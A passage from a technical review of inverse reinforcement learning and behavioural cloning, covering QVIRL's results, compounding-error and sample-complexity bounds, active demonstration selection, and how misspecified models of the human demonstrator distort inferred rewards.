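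Optimising for CVaR raised QVIRL's CVaR only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered its mean return by almost 17 points. Even this policy had a CVaR 12 points below ValueWalk's. QVIRL therefore seems to describe the middle of the posterior better than the worst cases, which are a main reason for wanting a posterior.

A good estimate of uncertainty about the reward can help a planner avoid a possible danger. Suppose a shortcut in a small grid crosses one cell with an unknown reward, and the only demonstration does not show whether that cell is dangerous. A planner that uses the mean reward takes the shortcut, which has a Q-value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for the detour. A planner that subtracts two standard deviations from the reward takes the detour, because the shortcut's Q-value falls to 2.7.

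#### Larger tasks

On the spacecraft task and a simulated motorway, QVIRL reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning, and its results varied less between runs. The differences shrank with more data, and all the methods eventually performed about as well as the expert. Each training run took 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core.

QVIRL's developers also trained it on two Atari games, using the screen images and 20 demonstrations per game.

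| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

Training QVIRL on a graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders. QVIRL and IQ-Learn performed within each other's margins of error, so keeping a distribution over rewards reduced performance little, if at all, and did not improve it. In Pong, a cloned policy did nearly as well. QVIRL assigned a higher probability to the expert's actions in new recordings than any other method did. Nobody has a reference posterior for games of this size, so the evidence that QVIRL's intervals have the right width comes only from small grids.

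#### Asking for the next demonstration

A learner that estimates its own uncertainty can choose the states from which the expert's demonstrations start. On the random grids, each method could request up to 30 short demonstrations, starting from the states expected to reveal most about the reward. QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. AVRIL also needed extra planning, because the selection rule uses a distribution over Q-values that AVRIL does not provide. In the spacecraft task, QVIRL chose starting states from 100 candidates and did much better than with random choices.

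#### Limits

QVIRL handles only a finite list of actions, because both the softmax and Clark's method go through the actions one by one. Its Gaussian family also cannot represent every posterior. In Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 experiments on a nine-cell grid, the distributions of some rewards were strongly skewed, and some pairs of rewards had a sharp boundary between possible and impossible combinations.

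QVIRL also needs data from outside the expert's usual states to give meaningful uncertainty estimates there. The network learns only from the transitions it receives, so QVIRL's developers recommend adding recordings from the learner's own attempts or from other behaviour. For continuous states, they also have to choose how much weight to give the prior relative to the demonstrations, which is unnecessary on grids. For the Atari games, they designed the prior by hand, with different weights for shapes and motion in each game.

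Like the other Boltzmann methods, QVIRL takes β as given. In a test with deliberately wrong values, setting β slightly too low did less harm than setting it too high. With very few demonstrations, a value below the true one gave the best results.

### Requirements by method

The table gives each method's largest setting among the applications described so far. AVRIL's entry refers to a 2025 project that Baur and colleagues cite.

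| Method | Simulator or transition model | Repeated planning | Largest setting shown | Uncertainty about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Not needed | No | Atari games from pixels | None |
| IRL with nested loops | Needed | Yes, for every adjustment | Google Maps routes, with 360 million parameters | None |
| IQ-Learn | Optional | No | Atari games from pixels | None |
| PolicyWalk | Transition probabilities | Yes, when the best policy changes | 1,000 states | Samples from the posterior |
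| KD-BIRL | Not needed, but requires other tasks with known rewards | No | Sepsis simulator with 46 measurements | Samples from an approximate posterior |
| ValueWalk | Transition probabilities on grids, recorded transitions elsewhere | No | Spacecraft landing with eight measurements | Samples of rewards and Q-values |
| AVRIL | Not needed | No | Reward models for language models | Gaussian, often too narrow |
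| QVIRL | Recorded transitions, preferably beyond the expert's states | No | Atari games from pixels | Gaussian, for rewards and Q-values |

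## How many demonstrations each approach needs

Demonstrations take an expert's time, so the number a method needs can matter more than its running time. The main worry with behavioural cloning is that small mistakes add up over a long task.

### Compounding error

When a cloned policy is used, its actions determine which states come next. If the policy is driving a car, one mistake can leave the car at an angle that appears in no demonstration, which can lead to further mistakes. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that such errors compound and derived a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

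*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for why the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability p at each step of an H-step task, never recovers, and loses 1 for that step and every later one. The first mistake happens at step t with probability p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ and leads to a loss of H − t + 1. With p = 0.001, the expected loss is 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and 18.8 for one of 200. If the clone recovered after each mistake, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

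Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, express the older bound in terms of the number of demonstrated trajectories, n. Up to a constant, the loss is at most

RH log(|Π| / δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. If the expert can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals H, and a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations.

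DAgger (2011) reduces this problem by letting the learner act and asking the expert for the right action in the states the learner reaches. Its bound replaces R with the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to correct, the number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to H. However, the expert has to be available throughout training.

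### A bound without the square

Foster and colleagues showed that ordinary cloning often needs far fewer demonstrations than the older bound suggests. They look at whether the clone and the expert disagree anywhere on a trajectory, rather than at average errors per step. If the expert is deterministic, the two behave identically until their first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same along the clone's trajectories as along the expert's. A clone that would disagree with the expert on 2 per cent of the expert's trajectories therefore loses at most 2 per cent of R, however long the task is.

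For a clone that maximises the log-probability of a deterministic expert's actions, this leads to

loss ≤ 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

The bound requires the expert's policy to be one of the candidates. The robot with three rooms and two actions has eight deterministic policies, so with 95 per cent confidence its loss is at most about 46R/n for a task of any length. If the robot could follow a different rule at each of 100 steps, it would have 2³⁰⁰ candidate policies, and the bound would be about 1,693R/n.

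The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed loss grows with H.

| | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | No growth | In proportion to H |
| Up to 1 reward per step | In proportion to H | In proportion to H² |

Most cloned policies are neural networks that use the same parameters at every step, so the middle column usually applies. Foster and colleagues proved that when parameters are shared in this way, querying the expert during training cannot improve the guarantee in general. It can still help in particular problems. For example, the expert's first action may be hard to imitate, but a mistake there may be easy to correct at the next step. A learner that can ask the expert about the second step then doesn't need to imitate the first.

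Experts who choose their actions partly at random are harder to imitate. The main term of the bound then falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so reducing the loss tenfold takes about 100 times as many demonstrations rather than 10. If each step's reward can be as high as 1, the number needed can again grow with H², and no algorithm avoids this in the worst case.

Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, scaling the rewards so that longer tasks did not offer more total reward. The loss did not grow significantly with the length of the task. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences call for a more complex policy. Each clone had the same network design as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. A clone of a human expert may not be able to do this, and more demonstrations cannot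 remove the resulting error.

### Continuous actions

With continuous actions, a clone may disagree with a deterministic expert on every trajectory, because even steering at 10.01 degrees when the expert steers at exactly 10 counts as a disagreement. The new bound is useless in that case. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous. If a deviation of 0.1 millimetres grew by 10 per cent at each step, it would reach about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

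The proof uses a smooth, deterministic expert and a stable system, in which disturbances die out on their own. The learner is not given the dynamics, and the demonstrations are compatible with two systems, where the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will therefore amplify small errors in at least one of them.

This result applies to every method that learns such a policy from demonstrations alone, including IRL without further interaction. The problem can be avoided if the dynamics are known or the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, and more complex policies can also help. The exponential growth is a worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but the policies cloned for it did not show this growth.

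Robotics engineers often use action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions and carries them out before predicting again. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, ordinary behavior cloning accumulated large errors. A more flexible type of policy did better, and improved further with chunks of four or eight actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more varied demonstrations as two ways to reduce compounding error.

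Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found a further reason why chunking works. They used 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old image performed as well as chunking. A cloned policy that sees only the current image cannot represent this delay, however many demonstrations it has.

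### Error rates for inverse reinforcement learning

Earlier guarantees for IRL fell as 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a rate of 1/n for an entropy-regularised expert and rewards that are weighted sums of d features. The rate applies to two quantities:

- the squared error of the weights, which counts an error only to the extent that it affects behaviour
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the learned policy, beyond what the best reward of this form would leave

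The demonstrations do not have to cover every state, but they must make it possible to determine the weights. In a deterministic environment where some choice of weights explains the expert exactly, the divergence is about d/(2n), where d is the number of features and n is a large number of trajectories. With ten features and 500 trajectories, that is 0.01. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can make the squared error in this setting fall faster than 1/n.

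The error itself still falls as 1/√n, like the standard error of the weight in the Sunday commute example.

An entropy-regularised expert acts randomly, and for random experts Foster and colleagues' bound on the lost reward depends on the square root of a divergence between trajectories. Halving the bound then takes four times as many demonstrations, rather than the twice as many it would take if the bound fell as 1/n.

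### Maximum likelihood and min-max IRL

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's rates are for min-max IRL, the approach behind maximum causal entropy IRL and GAIL. Min-max IRL chooses the reward that minimizes the gap between the best policy's return and the expert's, counting entropy bonuses. Maximum likelihood instead chooses the reward whose best policy makes the expert's actions most probable. With unlimited data, the two approaches give the same answer.

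The connection comes from an equation that holds for every trajectory:

(best achievable value) − (trajectory's total reward) + (luck) = −λ Σ log π(a | s)

Here π is the best policy for the reward and λ is the weight on entropy. Min-max IRL minimises the average of the first two terms, while maximum likelihood minimises the average of the right-hand side. Luck is how much better, in total, the states that occurred were than the average outcome of the actions taken. In a deterministic environment luck is zero, so the two approaches agree on any dataset. With random transitions, luck averages to zero only over many demonstrations.

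On the weekday commute, the motorway takes 15 minutes when clear and 35 when jammed, assuming the driver always leaves by the exit in a jam. It averages 19 minutes, compared with 20 for the back road. If the driver takes the motorway on 60 mornings out of 100, maximum likelihood with λ = 1 and no discounting gives a weight of −0.41 per minute, whatever the traffic was like on those days.

Min-max IRL matches the average travel time. If the 60 motorway trips include the expected 12 jams, the average is 19.4 minutes and the weight is again −0.41. With 13 jams, the average rises to 19.6 minutes, the expected average for a driver who takes the motorway on only 40 mornings. The weight becomes +0.41, which would mean the driver prefers longer journeys. One extra jam has such a large effect because it adds 20 minutes, while the routes differ by only one minute on average.

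Maximum likelihood avoids this sensitivity but can be harder to compute. When transitions are random, its objective can have several local optima, while the min-max objective is convex and has only the true optimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for entropy-regularised IRL can both make the best use of the data and run efficiently in such environments.

They also proved that cloning is equivalent to min-max IRL with rewards of the form λ log π, where π can be any candidate policy. This holds for any dataset, even with random transitions. The choice between IRL and cloning therefore depends on whether the expert's reward or policy is easier to describe. A driver who minimises travel time has a reward with one weight, but a policy for a whole city must specify a turn at every junction. If the driver instead follows a simple habit that none of the candidate rewards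 explains, cloning will need fewer demonstrations.

### When practice saves demonstrations

To benefit from a simple reward, a learner must know or discover the effects of its actions. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use demonstrations to learn the reward and practice in the environment to learn the transitions. Their method, MB-AIL, repeats four steps:

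1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Choose a reward under which the expert does better than the learner's policies so far.
3. Keep every transition model that fits the recordings well.
4. Among these models, find the combination of model and policy with the highest value under that reward.

The fourth step favours optimistic models, so the learner explores places that might turn out to be good.

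The table compares how many demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most ε, leaving out constants and minor terms. The total reward is at most 1, K is the number of candidate rewards, and σ² measures how much returns vary by chance.

| Expert | Environment | Cloning | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random or deterministic | σ² log \|Π\| / ε² | σ² log K / ε² |
| Deterministic | Random | log \|Π\| / ε | σ² log K / ε² |
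| Deterministic | Deterministic | log \|Π\| / ε | log K / ε |

Practice reduces the number of demonstrations needed when there are far fewer plausible rewards than plausible policies. If there is only one candidate reward, the learner needs no demonstrations. But cloning can need fewer demonstrations than MB-AIL when a deterministic expert acts in a random environment. The number grows with 1/ε for cloning and 1/ε² for MB-AIL, where ε is the acceptable loss. For a loss of 0.01, these factors are 100 and 10,000. The difference arises because a clone only has to match the expert's actions, while MB-AIL compares total rewards, which vary by chance.

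Li and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated robots, with 64 expert trajectories for each.

| Robot | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 |
| Walking | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 |

GAIL also practises in the environment, so practice alone does not explain MB-AIL's large lead on the humanoid. These savings are useful only where practice is safe and easy, as it often is in a simulator.

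### What a Bayesian learner gains from one choice

In Bayesian IRL, one can calculate the value of a single demonstrated action. Suppose that under one candidate reward the road is worth 1 more than the grass, and under the other the grass is worth 1 more than the road. The two are equally probable at first. With the softmax model, each choice of road multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by e^β, and each choice of grass divides them by e^β. If the driver really prefers the road, an average choice adds

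β(e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

to the logarithm of the odds. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 4.6, so dividing 4.6 by this gain gives the approximate number of choices needed.

| β | How often the driver takes the road | Average gain per choice | Choices needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.005 | About 920 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | About 10 |
| 5 | 99% | 4.9 | About 1 |

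When β is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of choices needed. Halving the difference between the two surfaces has the same effect, so choices between nearly equal options are not very informative.

A very consistent expert quickly reveals which option is better, but takes longer to reveal by how much. Suppose the road is worth 1 more than the grass, and the analyst wants to rule out a difference of 2. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 against 2 takes about 56 choices with β = 1 but about 170 with β = 5, because the more consistent driver almost never takes the grass whether the difference is 1 or 2.

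In the earlier example, choices between road and grass can't show whether gravel is safe, however many there are, because each choice leaves the odds between the candidates that reward gravel and those that penalize it unchanged.

### Choosing where to ask

In active IRL, the learner chooses the state in which the expert's next demonstration starts. It can pick the state with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the demonstration would reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In the gravel example, after the expert has chosen road over grass three times, another choice between road and grass would provide 0.008 bits of information about which of the three candidate rewards is true. A choice between road and gravel would provide 0.50 bits.

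Some of this information may be irrelevant to the learner's own decisions. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask where the current policy might do worst. Their method, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior and plan with the MAP reward.
2. For each possible starting state, compute the 95 per cent quantile of the policy's loss over the sampled rewards.
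3. Ask the expert what to do in the state with the highest quantile, and update the posterior.
4. Stop when the highest quantile falls below a limit set by the user.

In one example, a robot sees a person put a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the middle, or above a cup, or may not care where it goes. The robot considers 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asks about the one with the highest risk. In tests with simulated answers, this method led to smaller placement errors than asking about random arrangements.

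In one grid test, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. Brown and colleagues made rewards sparse in this type of grid so that few states would be informative. In another test, where rewards were spread over the whole grid and the person marked the good and bad parts of the robot's own attempts, ActiveVaR had only a small advantage over random questions. A method based on information gain learned more from each critique, but took 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

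*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows how earlier rules for choosing which demonstrations to request can fail. ActiveVaR may query a starting state when the risky decision comes much later. A rule from 2023 requests demonstrations that start where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One test grid contains a jail that the expert cannot leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert acts at random, and the rule kept requesting demonstrations from the jail that provided no information.

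The paper's own method, PAC-EIG, searches for a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that the probability of losing ε or more is at most δ. It compares the policy's action in each state with every alternative and classifies it as no worse, slightly worse or clearly worse. It then requests the demonstration expected to be most informative about these classifications. Once PAC-EIG has established which action is better, it doesn't need to measure by how much. A second method, Reward-EIG, continues to request demonstrations because it is designed to learn the reward itself.

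Bajgar and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average number of questions PAC-EIG needs, the first such guarantee for active IRL with an expert who makes mistakes. The limit is very loose. For the robot with three rooms, a discount factor of 0.5 and β = 0.4, the limit is about 96,000 questions to reach ε = 1 and δ = 0.1.

In simulations, the methods needed far fewer demonstrations. On grids of 100 cells with two possible starting points, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 questions. Without this weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as ActiveVaR. ActiveVaR also roughly matched the new methods on grids of 64 cells where the task could start anywhere. In the grid with the jail, the new methods found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. The simulated experts followed the Boltzmann model exactly, and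 the learner was given β and the transition probabilities.

### Choosing the environment

Sometimes no starting state in the current environment can resolve the ambiguity. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) lets the learner choose the environment as well. For each available environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret, which is the average loss compared with someone who knows the true reward. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this minimum regret is largest.

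In the example where gravel is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1, the regret is 0.9 if the vehicle has to choose between road and gravel, and 0 if there is only road. The rule also avoids mazes with no way out, because knowing the reward would not help there.

In one test, an expert went to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. The learner could add or move walls, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze. It had located all three goals after seeing demonstrations in three mazes it designed. Demonstrations in a single maze revealed only the nearest goal. Placing walls at random did not reveal all three goals, and sometimes made every goal unreachable.

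Kleine Buening and colleagues then applied the idea to AIRL in continuous tasks, giving each method 50 demonstrations. The table shows performance in new environments with different walls, body shapes or gravity. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means the expert's performance.

| Method | Environments for the demonstrations | Maze | Hopping | Running | Swimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
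| AIRL | Chosen by the learner | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL | Chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL | One | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

For hopping and running, the benefit came from using several environments, and choosing them at random worked at least as well as letting the learner choose. The learner's choices gave higher scores than random ones in the maze and for swimming. Cloning was the best method for swimming, where the expert's original actions still worked well after the changes.

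In the maze, AIRL did not improve significantly with more demonstrations in the same environment. When the learner chose the environments, AIRL improved until it had seen about 25 demonstrations. Choosing environments takes considerable extra computation, because the number of policies the learner has to train grows with the square of the number of environments.

### Other data

Many methods can learn from fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning because they use additional data. For example, ValueWalk and QVIRL both use recorded transitions, and they needed fewer demonstrations than competing methods on small control tasks.

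One kind of data cannot always replace another. A simulator can show where a gravel track leads, but the learner still needs a demonstration, a ranking or other feedback to infer whether the driver minds the gravel.

| Additional data | Examples of methods that use it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded transitions | ValueWalk, QVIRL, GenPQR | Show the effects of actions when there is no model of the environment |
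| A simulator or a real environment for practice | GAIL, AIRL, MB-AIL | Shows where the learner's own policy leads |
| Trajectories from non-experts | QVIRL | Cover states that the expert avoids |
| Rankings of trajectories | Bayesian REX | Allow learning from mediocre demonstrations |
| Answers from the expert during training | DAgger, ActiveVaR, PAC-EIG | Provide the right action in states missing from the demonstrations |
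| Demonstrations from tasks with known rewards | KD-BIRL | Show how behaviour depends on the reward |

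## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

More demonstrations help IRL only if the analyst interprets them correctly. Every IRL method, whether it returns a posterior or a single reward, relies on a model of the expert. The model may assume, for example, that the expert never makes mistakes or that the expert's mistakes follow a softmax distribution.

People do not fit either description exactly. Most IRL methods also assume that the expert discounts the future by the same factor at every step and is neutral about risk. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that people put extra weight on immediate rewards and often care about risk. They expect every usable model to be wrong to some degree, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and decision science. Statisticians call this mismatch misspecification.

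### A habit that looks like a preference

Suppose a driver values the road at 1 and the grass at 0, but takes the grass 60 per cent of the time out of habit. An analyst assumes the driver chooses by a softmax with β = 1, and considers two rewards, the true one and its reverse, equally probable at the start. Each choice of grass adds 1 to the log odds for the wrong reward and each choice of road subtracts 1, so the log odds rise by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per choice.

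| Choices observed | Logarithm of the odds | Odds in favour of the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7 to 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 490 million to 1 |

The arithmetic is correct. The two rewards predict that the driver will take the grass 27 or 73 per cent of the time, and 73 is closer to 60. With enough data, the analyst might notice that both predictions are wrong. But if the analyst allows the rewards of the two surfaces to differ by any amount, the posterior concentrates around a preference for grass of about 0.41, which predicts 60 per cent. With a flat prior, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.29 after 50 choices and 0.06 after 1,000. Because this model fits the record perfectly, checking its predictions against these choices would not reveal the error.

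Cautious planning does not help either. After 50 choices, the true reward has a posterior probability of about 1 in 22,000. The average return from grass over the worst 5 per cent of the posterior is then 0.999, so a planner that maximises CVaR would still choose the grass.

Behavioural cloning needs no model of the driver's reasons, but it copies the driver's habit. The clone takes the grass 60 per cent of the time and gets an average reward of 0.4 per choice, while a planner with the wrong reward always takes the grass and gets nothing. IRL can correct an expert's occasional slips, as in the earlier example of the driver with β = 1, but it infers a reward that favours a frequent mistake, so the planner makes that mistake every time.

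### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which departures from a model are harmless. They assumed unlimited data and asked whether the inferred reward would still have the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it would rank all policies in the same order. The table gives their results when the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

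| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert takes the best actions most often in every state | A wrong β |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The second row explains the driving example. The Boltzmann model can handle an expert whose mistakes follow a different pattern, provided that each mistake is less common than the right action. The driver violates this condition by choosing grass 60 per cent of the time.

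A wrong β is harmless here because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. Brown and Niekum's bounds failed when β was too high, but their setup had only a few demonstrations and a fixed size for the reward weights, so the scale could not adjust.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even small errors in these do not guarantee similar rewards, as Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022 that they would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards by removing shaping and S′-redistribution from each, scaling what is left to length 1, and halving the straight-line distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.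 However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, no method based on the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

The robot operator shows how this can happen. Suppose the operator's discount factor is 0.5 and the analyst assumes 0.51. The following reward fits the operator's behaviour under the analyst's assumption:

- −1,020 for entering the charging bay
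- 990 for each step of staying there
- 2,010 for leaving
- 0 for everything else

This reward is the original 10 per step in the bay, plus shaping terms that cancel at a discount factor of 0.51. At 0.51, entering the bay and staying is worth about 10, so the robot should go in. At the true discount factor of 0.5, it is worth −30, so a planner would keep the robot out.

This is a worst case, and an analyst whose prior restricts rewards to the range from −10 to 10 would never infer such numbers. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

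They also proved that small errors in the observed policy can lead to a distance of almost 1. Suppose the road is worth 5.01 and the grass 5. With β = 1, a driver takes the road 50.25 per cent of the time. If the values are swapped, the driver takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the estimated frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This reversal is the largest possible error under the distance measure, which ignores the size of the rewards, although acting on the wrong preference would lose only 0.01 of reward per choice.

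### Experiments with wrong models

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion, although it showed that when actions are continuous, an expert can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. In its example, the analyst sees one action, a number between 0 and 1. If the reward parameter is below 0.001, the true expert is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around that action. The interval can be so narrow that the expert's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the observed action is then strong evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, and the analyst misreads it. Hong and colleagues consider such an expert unlikely, because the example places the bias exactly where the observed action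 happens to fall.

They then proved a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the expert and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the states the expert visits. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves as the reward parameters change, and the bound requires it to be positive everywhere. The habitual driver fails this requirement because choices made purely out of habit do not depend on the reward. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates it. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave this condition mostly unexamined and assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false.

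Hong and colleagues varied the size of several biases in simulated experts. On small grids, some experts underestimated a 30 per cent chance of moving in the wrong direction, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In a spacecraft landing game, some misjudged the engine's power and others were still learning to fly. In each case, the reward error grew steadily with the divergence between expert and model.

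Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on these recordings to represent human behaviour, then moved the analyst's model step by step from a near-optimal player towards the clone. The estimate of where the players were trying to land improved as the model got closer to the clone.

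Each of these tests had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad or the value of a goal. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow any reward function, so an error can go unnoticed in many more ways. The two sets of results are compatible and suggest that a rough model of the expert is safer when the analyst already knows most of the reward.

Even with few unknowns, a wrong model of the demonstrator can make reward inference considerably worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference using the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann expert with β = 10. In random MDPs and a driving task, the wrong assumption harmed inference far more than any differences between the types of irrationality did. For example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead might walk to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. Under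 the Boltzmann model, this behaviour would mean that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

### Can behaviour alone reveal the right model?

An analyst might hope to learn the expert's preferences and the expert's irrationality from the same record. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their argument applies even if the analyst knows the expert's whole policy:

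1. Behaviour results from a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns preferences into actions, including all the person's biases.
2. Any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.
3. The analyst therefore needs a reason to favour some pairs of planner and reward. The natural candidate is Occam's razor, which favours the pair that the shortest computer program can describe.
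4. Some absurd pairs are almost as short as the shortest possible pair.
5. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program.
6. The pair that people would consider reasonable is longer than the absurd ones.

The operator who always steers the robot right illustrates steps 4 and 5. Three different explanations predict these same actions. The operator may want nothing and simply go right, may get a reward for each move to the right and look no further ahead, or may hate the charging bay and be trying to get the worst possible result.

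The absurd explanations in step 4 do not need a list of every action in every situation, which would be much longer than a compact preference. The shortest program for the behaviour may itself calculate actions from preferences, and an absurd explanation can use that program and label the result differently. For the same reason, observing the expert in more environments may not help, although it can reduce the ambiguity that remains under a correct model.

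Program length depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently contrived language the reasonable pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs of steps 4 and 5 therefore apply to languages that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few symbols. Most ordinary languages can, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Step 6 is plausible but unproven. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a realistic account of human bias needs. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to specify by how much. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Even if step 6 is false, the analyst still can't tell a preference from its opposite, because of step 5.

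The strongest reply is that people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. A simple example is the softmax assumption that people choose better actions more often, which rules out the operator who hates the bay. Asking the operator does not avoid the problem entirely, because the answer is also behaviour, and the analyst has to assume that it is sincere. IRL can still be useful, but the analyst has to justify the model of the expert with something other than a good fit to the expert's behaviour.

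### Inferring β and the expert's beliefs

The simplest repair is to infer β along with the reward, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did. In the habit example, the true reward fits best with β = 0, which treats the driver's choices as random, and the reversed reward fits best with β of about 0.41. With each reward at its best β, the record of 50 choices is only 2.7 times as probable under the reversed reward as under the true one, compared with 22,000 times when β was fixed at 1. But after 500 choices in the same proportions, the ratio is about 24,000. Inferring β delays the wrong conclusion but does not prevent it, because a positive β still means that better actions are more common.

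An analyst can instead measure β in tasks where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists several earlier projects that estimated parameters of the expert's behaviour this way. If the analyst knew that the road was better, the driver's choices would imply a β of about −0.41, and the analyst could use that value to correctly interpret the same habit in similar drivers. But this method assumes that one number describes the expert's mistakes everywhere, so the analyst would also conclude that these drivers usually choose the worse of any two options, which may be wrong for road and gravel.

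Some mistakes come from false beliefs. A commuter who stays on the motorway during roadworks may like motorways, or may not have heard about the roadworks. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward and the expert's beliefs about the transitions together. They look for the combination that maximises the average of

log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

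where π is the best policy given the inferred reward and beliefs, and P̂ is the transition probability that the expert is assumed to believe in. The second term comes from a prior that the expert understands the environment, and λ sets its strength. Without this prior, the method could explain almost any action by supposing that the expert expects it to lead somewhere good.

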